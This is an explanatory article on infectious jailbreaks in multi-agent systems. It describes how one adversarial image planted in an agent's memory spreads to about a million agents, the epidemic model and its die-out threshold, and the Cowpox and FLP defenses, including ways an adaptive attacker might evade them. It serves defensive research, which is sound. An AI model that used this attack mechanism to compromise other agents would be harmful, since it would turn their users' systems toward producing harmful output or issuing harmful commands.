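# The Agent Smith model of infectious jailbreaks and its condition for a working defense

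## What is an infectious jailbreak, and what did the Agent Smith experiments show?

An infectious jailbreak is an attack on a group of AI agents that spreads from one agent to the next through their ordinary conversation. After compromising one agent, the attacker does nothing further. Gu, Zheng and colleagues introduced the term in *Agent Smith* (2024) and demonstrated the attack in simulations with up to a million agents. They also derived a condition under which such an infection must die out, but left open how to build a practical defense that meets it.

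An agent here is a language model set up to act as well as to answer. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the model plans, acts through tools, reads the results and plans again. Developers also run agents in groups that exchange messages and delegate work to one another. Many agents have a memory, a store of recent messages, files or images that the software feeds back into the model at later steps. Memory matters here because whatever gets into it can keep influencing an agent after the conversation that brought it in has ended.

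Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for violent or abusive text. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce harmful output when it should refuse. For a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, the input can be an image, which may look ordinary to a person.

Most jailbreaks affect only the model that receives them, so an attacker who wants to compromise a thousand agents has to reach each one. An infectious jailbreak removes that need by spreading from agent to agent. One agent holds the harmful input in its memory and sends it to a partner during normal conversation, and the partner stores it and later sends it on.

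Related attacks go by other names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "cascading infection" for malicious instructions that travel between agents through messages or handoffs. It credits Lee and Tiwari (2024) with the name "prompt infection" for a version in which the instructions replicate themselves. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) keeps the original term, "infectious jailbreak".

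Eight people from Sea AI Lab, the National University of Singapore and Singapore Management University wrote the Agent Smith paper. Xiangming Gu, Xiaosen Zheng and Tianyu Pang contributed equally, and their co-authors were Chao Du, Qian Liu, Ye Wang, Jing Jiang and Min Lin. Pang led the project, and Gu and Zheng worked on it as interns at Sea AI Lab. Zheng was also Jiang's doctoral student at Singapore Management University. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna in 2024. Its title refers to the character in the *Matrix* films who turns other people into copies of himself.

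### One chat round

Each simulated agent had a multimodal language model, a text history of its last three exchanges, an album of ten images, and a search component that picked an image from the album. In most runs every agent used the same model, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which anyone can download. The agents differed in their role descriptions and starting images. The researchers took most of this material from data sets about the video game *Animal Crossing*. For example, an agent might be a snooty frog whose hobby is nature, with pictures of a pop-up toaster and a kitchen island in its album.

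In each chat round, the simulation randomly splits the population in half, into questioners and answerers, and pairs each questioner with one answerer. The questioner's model uses its text history to write a short plan for choosing a picture. The search component picks the image in the album that best fits the plan. The questioner then generates a question about that image and sends both to the answerer, which generates an answer.

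Without an attack, the agents' exchanges are mundane. In one example, the questioner sends a picture of a hanging planter and asks what plant is in it, and the answerer replies that it is a small potted plant with green leaves.

After the exchange both agents add the question and answer to their text histories, but only the answerer adds the image to its album. If the album is full, the oldest image drops out. Images thus travel one way, from questioner to answerer. (A web summary by Gu and colleagues has the image going into the questioner's album. This must be a slip, since the questioner already holds it.)

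To start an infection, the researchers placed a harmful image in one agent's album. When that agent becomes a questioner, it tends to pick the harmful image, which tends to trigger harmful output from both partners. The answerer now has the image too and can send it to another agent the next time it is the questioner.

An agent is a carrier if its album holds the harmful image, and it is infected if it is also producing the harmful output. In practice, carriers quite often produce no harmful output. When a carrier answers a clean questioner, for example, it responds to the questioner's clean image, so its answer is normal and anyone who watched only that exchange would see nothing wrong.

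The pairing rule also explains why the spread is exponential at first. A carrier is the questioner in about half of the rounds, and while nearly all agents are clean, each of those rounds can turn one carrier into two. The number of carriers can therefore grow by about half per round. At that pace, one carrier becomes almost 300 in 14 rounds, although in a real run growth slows once clean partners become scarce. Doubling the population adds fewer than two rounds to the time needed to infect the same share of agents.

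### The runs with 256 agents

The main experiments, all from 2024, used 256 agents and one seeded album. An agent's output counted as harmful only if it exactly reproduced a chosen harmful sentence. The researchers took these sentences from AdvBench, a standard collection of 574 harmful strings. They excluded 28 strings because the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful responses when fed them directly, without any attack. Results are averages over five target sentences.

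Gu and colleagues reported the cumulative infection ratio, which is the share of agents that have produced the harmful output at least once, and the current infection ratio, which is the share producing it in the present round. In their low-diversity setting, the agents exchanged short, plain questions and answers. In the high-diversity setting, the agents were instructed to play their roles and wrote at greater length. For example, an agent cast as a snooty mouse picked a picture of a cushion and said it needed to unwind after a long day as the center of attention. The ranges below cover four versions of the harmful image.

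| Conversation and measure | Round 8 | Round 16 | Round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity, cumulative | 23% | 94% | 99.6% |
| Low diversity, current | 14% | 90–91% | 99% |
| High diversity, cumulative | 17–21% | 88–92% | 99.5–99.6% |
| High diversity, current | 10–12% | 81–87% | 98–99% |

In the low-diversity setting, 240 of the 256 agents had produced the harmful sentence by round 16, and all but one had by round 24. These cumulative figures were identical for all four versions of the image. Most likely the image worked almost every time, so only the random pairing of agents limited the spread.

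Varied conversation made the attack harder but delayed it only slightly. The high-diversity runs needed one or two more rounds to reach a cumulative infection ratio of 90%, and by round 24 there was hardly any difference. The infection spread at about the same speed when the agents' text history was lengthened from three exchanges to as many as fifteen, but it slowed when their album was shortened.

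For comparison, the group considered an attacker who jailbreaks one agent per round by ordinary means. If every attempt succeeds, 32 rounds yield 32 agents, or one eighth of the population. This is a generous upper bound because it includes agents that have since lost the harmful input from memory. The number compromised at any one moment cannot exceed a limit set by the length of the album. The gap between this attack and an infectious one widens with scale. Gu and colleagues noted in their conference talk that this attacker would need a million rounds to jailbreak a million agents.

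Two cruder attacks compromised no agents. The group placed written instructions either inside a picture or in an agent's chat history, telling the agent to produce and spread harmful text. The result applies only to these instructions and this model, so other text attacks may still spread between agents. Wu and colleagues cite Lee and Tiwari's prompt infection as one that does.

The image attack also failed in some high-diversity runs where Gu and colleagues allowed only very slight alterations to the image. They examined three of these runs. The infection ratio rose very slowly in one, dropped suddenly in another, and stayed low throughout in the third. In all three, carriers kept passing the image to their partners at a high rate, but the share of carriers whose output matched the target sentence fell.

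Some of that fall came from counting only exact matches. The agents often wrote something close to the target, with a few words changed or an irrelevant phrase added. On an automatic rating service's scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), the late-round output of the three runs averaged 0.95, 0.63 and 0.58. The exact-match figures therefore probably understate how much harmful text the agents produced. The failures also show that a population's output can look fairly healthy while the image is still passing between agents.

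### Other models and other kinds of harm

A population of identical models is easy to attack in one respect, because an image that works on one agent should work on all of them. The group therefore repeated the experiment with other models. The attack spread among agents built on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and among agents built on InstructBLIP, another multimodal model that anyone can download.

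They then mixed the two families, giving half of the 256 agents LLaVA-1.5 and the other half InstructBLIP. By the end of the run, almost all agents of both kinds were infected. This is good evidence that mixing models does not by itself make a population safe. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who does not know which models the agents run, because the group had access to both models when preparing the image. The experiment does not show whether an image prepared for one model would also spread among agents running an unfamiliar one.

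The harmful output can also be a command, since agents often act by writing commands in a fixed format that other software carries out. The researchers chose a harmful command as the target, and nearly all the agents had produced it before round 24. The function behind the command was only a placeholder, so the experiment measured whether agents would issue the command and caused no damage. The harm such a command could do elsewhere would depend on what the agents had permission to do.

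### The million-agent run

The description of the best-known result needs correcting. According to the caption of the paper's opening figure, the attacker puts the image into the memory of one randomly chosen agent out of a million, and the infection ratio reaches nearly 100% after 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues repeat this account in their web summary.

In the body of the paper, however, Gu and colleagues say they inserted the same image into the albums of 1,024 agents, roughly one in a thousand, to save computation. They describe the opening figure as a plot of that run. The slides for their talk also give a starting share of 1/1,024.

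The rate of spread supports the larger starting number of 1,024 carriers. If carriers multiply by about 1.5 per round at best, a single carrier needs about 17 rounds to become 1,024. A million-agent run that began with one carrier would take around 40 rounds to infect nearly everyone, even with an image that worked every time. Starting with one carrier in every 1,024 agents, the same calculation gives about 96% infected at round 22, and the measured rate was 96.23%. The caption is almost certainly wrong about the seeding, and the figure of 27 to 31 rounds belongs to a run with 1,024 seeded agents. The "single image" in the paper's title is still accurate, because all 1,024 albums received the same one.

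Even with the head start, running 32 rounds with a million agents took eight high-end graphics processors nearly a month, and the group had the computing resources to test only one harmful target at this size. They also ran two smaller populations with the same starting share of infected agents, 16 out of 16,384 and 128 out of 131,072. At round 22, the current infection ratios were 95.03% and 96.02%, very close to the figure for a million agents. A larger population therefore did not slow an infection that had already reached a thousandth of the agents.

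The evidence that one seeded agent is enough comes from groups much smaller than a million. In addition to the runs with 256 agents, the researchers seeded a single agent among 1,024, and the infection reached the same levels after a short delay. Nothing in the way the image spreads suggests that a million agents would behave differently, given the extra rounds, but the researchers did not test this.

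## How does the model work, and when does it say an infection dies out?

Gu and colleagues described the spread with one equation for the share of agents that hold the harmful image. Whether the infection dies out depends on two quantities in the equation, the chance of catching the image and the chance of losing it.

### From one chat round to an equation

The share of carriers is c. The model has three probabilities:

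- The infection rate, β, is the chance that a carrier acting as questioner turns a clean answerer into a carrier. The answerer stores whatever image it receives, so in the simulations β is the chance that the questioner's search component picks the harmful image.
- The recovery rate, γ, is the chance that a carrier stops being one in a given round, because the image has dropped out of its album.
- The symptom rate, α, is the chance that a carrier produces the harmful output in a given round. The share of infected agents is therefore p = αc.

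Gu and colleagues treated all three as constants, while noting that the real values may change from round to round.

In a population of N agents, each round has N/2 pairs. Since the pairing is random, the chance that a pair consists of a carrier as questioner and a clean agent as answerer is c(1 − c). Such a pair produces a new carrier with probability β, so the expected number of new carriers is (N/2) × βc(1 − c). Dividing by N gives the increase in the share of carriers, βc(1 − c)/2. In the same round a share γc of the population loses the image. In a large population the luck of individual pairings averages out, which leaves

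c(next round) = c + βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Gu and colleagues then treated time as continuous, because the resulting equation has an exact solution:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The 2 is there because images travel only from questioner to answerer, and each agent is the questioner only half the time. If images passed both ways in every exchange, the 2 would disappear and new infections would occur at twice the rate.

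This is the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a basic epidemiological model that Barabási describes in *Spreading Phenomena* (2014), a chapter of his textbook on networks. In this model, individuals who recover can catch the disease again. This fits the agents because losing the image doesn't protect them from receiving it again. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which the simulation ensures by design, though the assumption fits human populations poorly.

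### The die-out condition

While carriers are rare, nearly every partner is clean, so an average carrier creates β/2 new carriers per round. It also has a chance γ of no longer being a carrier after each round. The infection grows if β/2 is larger than γ and shrinks if β/2 is smaller, which gives the die-out condition β ≤ 2γ.

Epidemiologists usually express the same threshold in terms of the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes in an otherwise clean population. Here a carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and creates β/2 new carriers in each, so the reproduction number is β/(2γ), and the infection dies out when this is 1 or less. LibreTexts' *The SIS Model* derives the general version by multiplying the chance that a case is still infectious at each moment by the infections it would cause then, and adding up the results over time.

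If β is 0.8 and half the agents carry the image at the start, the exact solutions give the following shares of carriers for three recovery rates.

| Recovery rate γ | Reproduction number | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 75% | 75% | stays at 75% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 10% | 2.4% | falls to zero, roughly as 1/t |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5% | 0.0008% | falls to zero exponentially |

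When β exceeds 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, where new infections and recoveries balance. This level doesn't depend on the starting share. In the first example, a population that began with 90% carriers would fall to 75%, and one that began with a single carrier would normally rise to the same level.

At exact equality the infection dies out, but slowly. After 100 rounds, a population of a million would still have about 24,000 carriers, compared with about eight when γ is 0.5. A defense that only just meets the condition could therefore leave many agents compromised for a long time. *Stochastic contagion models without immunity* (Kovacevic, 2018) gives the same 1/t decline for the general SIS model and notes that, at or below the threshold, the infection disappears from any starting level. In this model, a defense that meets the condition would therefore also clear an infection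 that was already widespread.

New infections can still occur when the condition is met. With a reproduction number of 0.8, one carrier infects 0.8 others on average, those infect 0.64 more, and so on, for an average total of five carriers, including the first.

Later papers on defenses have adopted this threshold. *Cowpox* (2025) reuses the equation and the plateau. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* uses the same factor of two and describes the share of infected agents as rising steadily whenever the infection probability is more than twice the recovery probability. In Gu and colleagues' equation, the share rises under that condition only while it is below the plateau.

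To check their solutions, Gu and colleagues simulated random pairings among 16,384 agents, with chosen values for the probabilities, and the results matched the theory. The check shows that they solved the equation correctly and that 16,384 agents are enough for luck to average out. It is no evidence about language models, since the researchers chose the probabilities that a real model's behavior would have determined. (The run with 16,384 LLaVA agents was a separate experiment.)

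### Why a larger population adds so little time

Early in an outbreak, the number of carriers grows by the same factor every round, 1 + β/2 − γ. If the population is a thousand times larger, there must be a thousand times more carriers to reach the same share, which takes a fixed number of extra rounds. The time needed to reach a given share therefore grows with the logarithm of the population size, N.

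For an image that always spreads and never drops out (β = 1, γ = 0), Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. This figure comes from the continuous equation, in which carriers keep multiplying within a round and grow by a factor of about 1.65 per round. In the simulation the factor cannot exceed 1.5, so the round-by-round equation gives about 17 extra rounds (ln 1000 / ln 1.5).

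The round-by-round version also fits the million-agent run better. It matches the measured 96% at round 22, while the continuous equation gives 98.3%. The two equations have the same threshold and plateau, so the choice between them affects only the timing.

A defense that doesn't meet the condition can still slow the infection and reduce its reach. In the continuous equation, the infection takes 2 ln 1000 / (β − 2γ) more rounds to spread through a population a thousand times larger. With β at 0.8, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.35 increases this extra time from 23 rounds to 138 and lowers the plateau from 75% of agents infected to 12.5%. The infection still persists, but defenders have more time to notice it and fewer compromised agents to deal with.

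Neither equation includes the effect of chance at the start, when there may be only one carrier. An infection that would normally spread can disappear if that carrier loses the image before passing it on. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives the standard estimate that a single case starts a major epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R if the reproduction number R is above 1. When R is 4, that probability is 75%.

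The attacker's odds were better in the Agent Smith runs, where an album held ten images. A newly planted image drops out only after the agent holding it has been the answerer ten times. If the search component always picks the image, the attack fails at the first step only when all ten of those turns come before the agent's first turn as questioner, which has a one in 1,024 chance of happening.

### Why suppressing harmful output is not enough

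The symptom rate α determines how many carriers misbehave but does not affect how many carriers there are, so it does not appear in the die-out condition.

In the example with a 75% plateau, an α of 0.95 means that about 71% of agents are infected. If an operator installs a filter that blocks nearly all the harmful output and cuts α to 0.05, the infected share falls below 4%, but 75% of the agents still carry the image and pass it on. If the filter stopped working, the infected share would return to 71% at once, with no new attack.

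Something similar happened by accident in Gu and colleagues' three failed attacks, where β stayed high while α fell. In each round they calculated β as the rate at which carriers' search components picked the harmful image, and α as that rate multiplied by the rate at which the image, once picked, produced exactly the target sentence. They suggest that α fell because the agents' conversations moved on to material for which the image worked less well. They write that this restrained or stopped the infection, but that is true only of the harmful output they were counting.

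The calculation of α also shows which kinds of defense could help. Making the search component less likely to pick the harmful image lowers both α and β, which can bring a population closer to the die-out condition. Filtering what the model writes lowers only α, because in this set-up the software passes on the image whatever the agent says about it. If an attack spread through the harmful text itself, blocking the text would also block transmission. *Cowpox* makes the same distinction between an attack's "contagiousness" and its "pathogenicity".

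### What album length reveals about recovery

The model's weakest assumption is that γ is constant. Gu and colleagues reported no measured value for γ but noted that it depends on the album length, B. A longer album keeps an image for more rounds and so lowers γ.

The Agent Smith paper gives no numerical threshold, but the rules of the chat allow a rough estimate. An agent adds an image to its album only when it is the answerer, which is every second round on average. If no new copy arrives, the harmful image drops out after B additions, or about 2B rounds. That makes γ about 1/(2B), so the die-out condition becomes β ≤ 1/B.

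Counting turns gives the same result. During those 2B rounds the carrier is the questioner about B times, so it creates about βB new carriers while its partners are clean. With the standard album of ten images, β would have to be 10% or lower for the infection to die out, while 50% would be low enough with an album of two.

Gu and colleagues' experiments with different album lengths provide a test of the constant-γ model. The table's second column gives the highest plateau the model allows if γ is 1/(2B), reached when β is 1. The other columns give the ranges they measured across four versions of the image, with 256 agents.

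| Album length B | Highest plateau with constant γ | Infected at round 16 | Round when 90% were first infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44–56% | 23.0–23.8 |
| 4 | 75% | 72–80% | 18.2–19.0 |
| 6 | 83% | 86–90% | 16.2–18.0 |
| 8 | 88% | 86–90% | 16.4–18.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 78–90% | 16.6–18.4 |

The model fails most clearly for the album of two. Under the model, no more than half the agents should be carriers in the long run, even with a perfect image, but more than 90% were infected by about round 23. Infection also exceeded the model's limits for albums of four, six and eight. With an album of ten, the main high-diversity runs reached 98–99% by round 24, above the limit of 90%.

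This happens because carriers renew each other's copies of the image. Once the image is common, an agent often receives a fresh copy before the old one has dropped out, so it remains a carrier for much longer than 2B rounds. The constant-γ equation omits this effect because it includes only transmission to clean agents.

A better formula for the plateau treats each place in the album separately. In the long run, any one of an agent's last B images came from a carrier with probability c, and that carrier sent the harmful image with probability β. Each place therefore holds the harmful image with probability βc. An agent is clean only if all B places are clean, which gives

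c = 1 − (1 − βc)^B

When c is very small, the right-hand side is close to Bβc, so the infection can sustain itself only if βB is greater than 1, the same threshold as before. But the plateau is much higher. For an album of two and a β of 0.9, the new formula gives about 99% carriers, compared with 44% for the constant-γ version. The measured ratios fit the new formula far better.

Malaria researchers met the same problem long ago, because a person can carry several separate malaria infections at once and recovers only when the last one clears. Henry (2020), in *A hybrid model for the effects of treatment and demography on malaria*, warns that an SIS model with a constant recovery rate may therefore be a poor approximation. In his basic case, without treatment or deaths, a person who catches new infections at twice the rate at which a single infection clears stays infected about 3.2 times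 as long as a single infection lasts. The difference disappears when new infections are rare.

The die-out condition therefore requires measuring γ while carriers are rare. In a heavily infected population, agents seem to recover very slowly because new copies keep arriving, so a defense good enough to stop an outbreak could look inadequate. Estimating the reproduction number from the plateau is just as misleading. With an album of two and a β of 0.9, the reproduction number is 1.8, but putting the 99% plateau into the constant-γ formula would give about 80.

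Shortening the album is also a less reliable defense than the condition β ≤ 1/B suggests, because β can change as well. Going from ten images to six did not slow the attack, and for one version of the image, the infected share at round 16 rose from 78% to 88%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the search component being less likely to choose the harmful image from a long album, which contains more clean ones. A shorter album thus makes the harmful image drop out sooner but also makes it more likely to be sent. In these runs, the infection clearly slowed only at album lengths of four and two, and it still took over.

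Constant rates also failed in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), which followed alarm as it spread from one agent through a simulated evacuation shelter. The alarm persisted, as it can in an SIS model, but no single pair of values for β and γ fitted both phases of its course. The cause may be different there, since alarm is not a jailbreak and the agents don't store it in an album. Wu and colleagues argue more generally that the reproduction number has to be estimated for each deployment, because factors such as repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold.

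## Has any defense met the condition?

The die-out condition, β ≤ 2γ, gives defenders a target but no method for reaching it. When Gu and colleagues published it, they wrote that how to design a practical defense "remains an open and urgent question". Two teams have since built defenses that sharply cut Agent Smith infections in simulation, but neither team measured both β and γ, so neither has directly shown that its defense meets the condition.

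### Altering the images

Agents may resize or compress images when they store them, which can spoil an image that relies on fine detail to fool a model. Gu and colleagues tested this as a defense by applying random resizing, flipping and JPEG compression in runs with 256 agents. The infection still reached about 90% of the agents, although the current infection ratio then fluctuated noticeably. The attacker expected the changes, prepared the image to survive them and could alter it more visibly than in the main runs, so the test doesn't show how well the same changes would work against an unprepared attacker.

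The group suggested three stronger defenses for future work: adding examples of refusals to the model's instructions, cleaning incoming images with an image-generating model, and training a defense on examples of attacks (adversarial training). They warned that attackers could adapt to all three. The first would mainly change what the model writes, which would lower α. Cleaning images before agents store them could also lower β, if it removed whatever makes the search component pick the harmful image. None of the three would make an agent lose the image sooner.

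### Cowpox

*Cowpox*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, describes a defense that spreads through the agents' conversations, as the harmful image does. Its developers assumed that a defender controls only a few agents, since a large system might run on millions of phones and vehicles that no single defender can modify.

After an exchange, a language model inspects the guarded agent's output. If the output looks harmful, the guarded agent replaces the image that prompted it with a "cure", a harmless image that the search component is more likely to select than the harmful one. The guarded agent can then send the cure to its partners. An infected partner then holds both images but tends to select the cure, so it stops producing harmful output and passes on the cure instead. A clean agent that receives the cure is protected until the cure drops out of its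 album.

The inspector was the same small LLaVA model that the agents ran, and it answered yes or no. With one check per output, it was 84.7% accurate, with 2.8% false alarms and 12.5% misses. With three checks, any of which could raise the alarm, it was 89.1% accurate, with 7.9% false alarms and 3.0% misses. Each set of figures adds up to 100%, so the errors appear to be shares of all the outputs tested. That would mean the inspector missed more than 12.5% of the harmful outputs on a single check. If half of the outputs were harmful, it would have missed a quarter of them.

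The developers argue that a weak inspector is good enough because a guarded agent usually encounters the harmful image several times and needs to recognize it only once, and because few agents can raise false alarms.

The main Cowpox tests used 4 guarded agents in a population of 128. The share of agents infected at one time peaked at 55–78%, depending on the version of the harmful image and the type of cure, compared with 99–100% without Cowpox. By round 50 it had fallen to about 3% or less, while undefended populations were still at 94–99%. However, 84–92% of agents had already been infected at least once by round 32. The cure comes late because a guarded agent cannot respond until the harmful image reaches it.

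Some entries in the results table must be wrong. In three rows the current ratio at round 16 is higher than the cumulative one, which is impossible, and two of the undefended rows are almost identical. The errors don't affect the main pattern, in which infections rose, peaked and then nearly disappeared.

With 16 guarded agents, the peak fell to about 40%. When the developers enlarged the population to as many as 512 agents but still guarded only four, the peak came later and was higher. This suggests that the share of guarded agents matters more than their number. Guarding the same share of a million agents would take about 31,000.

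### What the Cowpox proof assumes

The developers also proved that Cowpox can eliminate an infection, but under a different condition from Gu and colleagues'. Their model divides the population into clean, infected and cured agents. A cured questioner converts an infected answerer with probability ε, and an infected questioner converts a cured answerer with probability η. If ε is larger than η, the infected share of the population falls to zero.

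The argument rests on the equation for the cured share:

dk/dt = k[ε(1 − k) − ηi]/2

The infected share i can be at most 1 − k, the share that isn't cured. The bracket is therefore at least (ε − η)(1 − k), which is positive until everyone is cured. The cured share keeps rising toward 100%, so the infected share approaches zero.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- The population is large and pairs up at random, and the probabilities are constant.
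- At least one agent already has the cure, so the proof does not cover the early rounds in which the harmful image spreads unopposed.
- The cure converts infected agents as easily as clean ones.
- The agents' chat history is unlimited, and the natural recovery rate γ is zero.

Under the last assumption, that γ is zero, the original condition β ≤ 2γ cannot hold for any image that spreads at all. The proof therefore shows another way to end an infection, which is to have something else spread faster.

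The two approaches can still be connected. A carrier is the answerer in half of the rounds and meets a cured questioner with probability k, so cures convert it at a rate of εk/2. Treating this as recovery, a newly planted copy of the harmful image dies out if

β(1 − k) + ηk ≤ εk

For example, if β and ε are both 0.8 and η is 0.1, about 53% of the agents must already have the cure. Cowpox can therefore meet a version of the die-out condition, but only after the cure has spread widely.

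The protection is also temporary, because cures drop out of albums just as the harmful image does. The search component selects the cure mainly when an agent's recent conversation contains harmful material, so it should select the cure less often as the outbreak fades. In the developers' tests, Cowpox worked better when agents had a longer chat history, which fits this account. With shorter albums, the infection peak was lower but more agents became infected at some point, because agents lost the cure and could catch the harmful image again.

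The developers tested Cowpox against an attacker who obtained the cure and used it to prepare a new harmful image. The image, released at round 65, caused a second, much lower peak. The developers argue that the defender has the easier task, because an attacker's image must be both harmful and preferred by the search component, while a cure only has to be preferred. They conclude that a cure exists for every harmful image. Even if that is true, a guarded agent still has to detect the new image and produce the cure in time. The test didn't cover an attacker who tries to get past the inspector, though the developers varied the inspector's instructions at random as a precaution.

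They acknowledge three other limits. Guarded agents tend to send the same one or two cures, which can make conversations monotonous. The cure cannot fully restore information that an agent lost. All the experiments used one simulated environment.

### Foresight-Guided Local Purification

Yue Ma, Ziyuan Yang and Yi Zhang proposed a different defense, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*. With FLP, every agent checks its own album and deletes suspicious images before it talks to another agent.

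The check relies on a harmful image making an agent repetitive. The agent simulates its next conversations by playing several characters, four by default, with different names and personalities, who talk in pairs about images from its album. If the agent is infected, the characters keep picking the same image and producing similar text, whereas a healthy agent's characters vary in both.

FLP measures the variety of images by their entropy, −Σ P log P, where P is the share of simulated conversations that used a given image. If every conversation uses the same image, the entropy is zero. A second measure compares the meaning of the simulated conversations. FLP treats the agent as infected if both measures fall below thresholds taken from healthy populations.

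FLP cleans the album differently depending on how suddenly the simulated conversations changed. An abrupt change suggests that the harmful image has just arrived, so the agent deletes its newest image and chat entry. Otherwise, the image has probably been there for some time, so the agent splits its album in half, tests each half, and keeps dividing the suspicious parts until they contain no more than three images, which it deletes.

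Ma, Yang and Zhang tested FLP on 128 agents, starting with four carriers. Across eight versions of the harmful image, the cumulative infection ratio never exceeded 5.47%, or seven agents, compared with 100% without a defense. In most cases the ratio was zero, so even the four original carriers never produced the harmful output.

In a separate test of detection on 800 agents, FLP found 88–100% of the carriers (its recall), depending on the version of the image. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 85–88%. It raised a false alarm for 6–7% of the clean agents.

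The researchers say that 70% of the agents in this test held the harmful image, but the precision figures fit a population in which only 30% did. This matters because precision falls as carriers become rarer. If only 4 of 128 agents were carriers, the same recall and false-alarm rate would make about two out of three alarms false.

False alarms can lead FLP to delete an agent's harmless images. In another test with 1,000 agents, 80% of them carriers, FLP removed 97.7% of the harmful images but kept only 80.6% of the harmless ones. Some loss is unavoidable when FLP deletes images in groups.

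Simulating four characters took twice as long as simulating one, and eight took four times as long, but the researchers gave no comparison with agents that run no defense. The chat rules allow a rough estimate. A real exchange takes three model outputs (a plan, a question and an answer), or 1.5 per agent. Checking an agent before a round with two pairs of simulated characters takes at least six outputs, which is at least four times the agent's share of a real exchange. The researchers suggest running the checks while agents are idle.

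They did not test FLP against an adapting attacker. They argue that such an attacker faces a conflict, because an image has to make agents repetitive to spread reliably, and FLP detects repetition. The argument is plausible for this attack, but the detection rule requires both signs of repetition, so an image that produced only one of them would go undetected.

### How the two defenses compare

Cowpox works mainly by lowering β. A cured agent may still hold the harmful image but is less likely to send it. FLP raises γ by deleting the image, so the agent can no longer pass it on, and the harmful output cannot return even if the defense later stops working.

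Only a few agents need to run Cowpox, and it worked almost as well in a population with two kinds of model and two kinds of search component. FLP has to run on every agent it protects, and Ma, Yang and Zhang did not test what happens if only some agents use it.

The defenses also differ in their effect on conversation. In the FLP tests with LLaVA agents, the cumulative variety of images retrieved over 64 rounds was 27–29% of that in a healthy population without any defense, 41–60% with Cowpox, and 100% with FLP. The FLP figure is exactly 100.00% at every round listed, so the researchers probably capped the measure. With another model, InternVL2, variety was 54% with FLP and 18% with Cowpox.

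A cure stays common only if it keeps spreading, so the cure itself must violate the die-out condition. Cowpox therefore inevitably causes some loss of variety.

Cowpox mostly performed worse in the FLP tests than in its own tests. The table gives the results for one version of the harmful image. The cumulative ratio under FLP was zero for all four models.

| Model | Cumulative, no defense | Cumulative, Cowpox | Highest current ratio, Cowpox | Current ratio at round 24, Cowpox |
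|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 94.5% | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| InternVL2 | 100% | 100% | 74.2% | 53.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 100% | 100% | 74.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 100% | 82.8% | 67.1% |

In the main tests by Cowpox's developers, the cumulative ratio never reached 95% within 64 rounds, but with three of the four models here, it passed 95% by round 14. The LLaVA result is mixed because its peak of 40.6% is well below the 69–71% that the developers reported for the same type of image. The figures for InternVL2 match those for InstructBLIP throughout, both with and without Cowpox, so one set is probably a copying error.

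Part of the difference may come from the set-up. Ma, Yang and Zhang started with four carriers, but Cowpox's developers designed it for an attack that starts with one. That would explain an earlier peak but probably not a higher total, since the developers found that starting with more carriers made the peak come earlier but hardly changed its height. Ma, Yang and Zhang also don't state how many agents they guarded with Cowpox, and that number strongly affects its performance. Even in their tests, Cowpox eventually brought infections to zero in the run they plotted over time.

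### Defenses tested on other attacks

Cowpox and FLP appear to be the only defenses tested on the Agent Smith image attack. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a safeguard that can rewrite an agent's reply to remove malicious content. Its tests covered malicious instructions, attacks through tools and attacks on memory. Against the Agent Smith image, rewriting replies would lower only α, like any other text filter.

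*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a test of "vaccines", invented memories in which an agent has already handled a malicious message safely. Seven agents in a simulated chemical research facility faced a jailbreak that spread as text. Without a defense, the system avoided an explosion in 76.7% of cases. That share rose to 83.3% when the memory showed the agent refusing the message, and to 90.0% when it also showed the agent warning others. The agents remained about as willing to accept unusual but harmless requests.

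### Do the results satisfy β ≤ 2γ?

The published results cannot settle whether Cowpox meets the condition. *Cowpox* estimates β from how often carriers pick the harmful image, and this estimate fell as the cure spread, but the paper defines no measure of γ. Its infection ratios count harmful output, so they don't show how many albums still held the image. Most copies probably disappeared eventually, since an album of ten keeps an image for only about 20 rounds unless a new copy arrives.

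The case for FLP is stronger. Ma, Yang and Zhang measured β, which stayed near zero from the start. They did not measure γ, but their other results allow an estimate. In the worst case FLP detected 88.4% of carriers, and it removed 97.7% of harmful images. If both figures apply in every round, a carrier has about an 86% chance of losing the image each round, which puts γ at about 0.86. Because β is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so any γ of 0.5 or more meets the condition.

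Another of their experiments supports this estimate. When they started with 32 carriers among 128 agents, infections fell to zero within two or three rounds. If γ were 0.86 and there were no new infections, 32 carriers would fall to about four after one round and to fewer than one after two.

FLP therefore very probably meets the condition against the attack as tested, though this is an inference from separate experiments. Any carriers that FLP repeatedly misses will recover much more slowly than average, and an attacker who adapts to FLP could lower its detection rate.

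The estimate also assumes that every agent runs FLP. With a γ of 0.86 and an image that always spreads, a protected carrier would infect about 0.6 others while carriers are rare. An unprotected carrier with an album of ten would infect about ten. The average would be 1 or less only if more than 95% of the agents ran the defense.

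## Does the condition carry over to the agent networks people deploy?

Gu and colleagues presented infectious jailbreaks as a warning that "reckless large-scale deployments" of multimodal agents cause far more severe problems than people had thought. Because the warning is about reckless deployment, it does not apply to every operator who lacks a defense that meets β ≤ 2γ. They thought the stakes were rising because developers were already building such agents into robots and virtual assistants and giving them memory and tools. Agents on phones could one day number in the billions. Teams of robots might also share the pictures they take, so a harmful image could spread between machines that can act on it.

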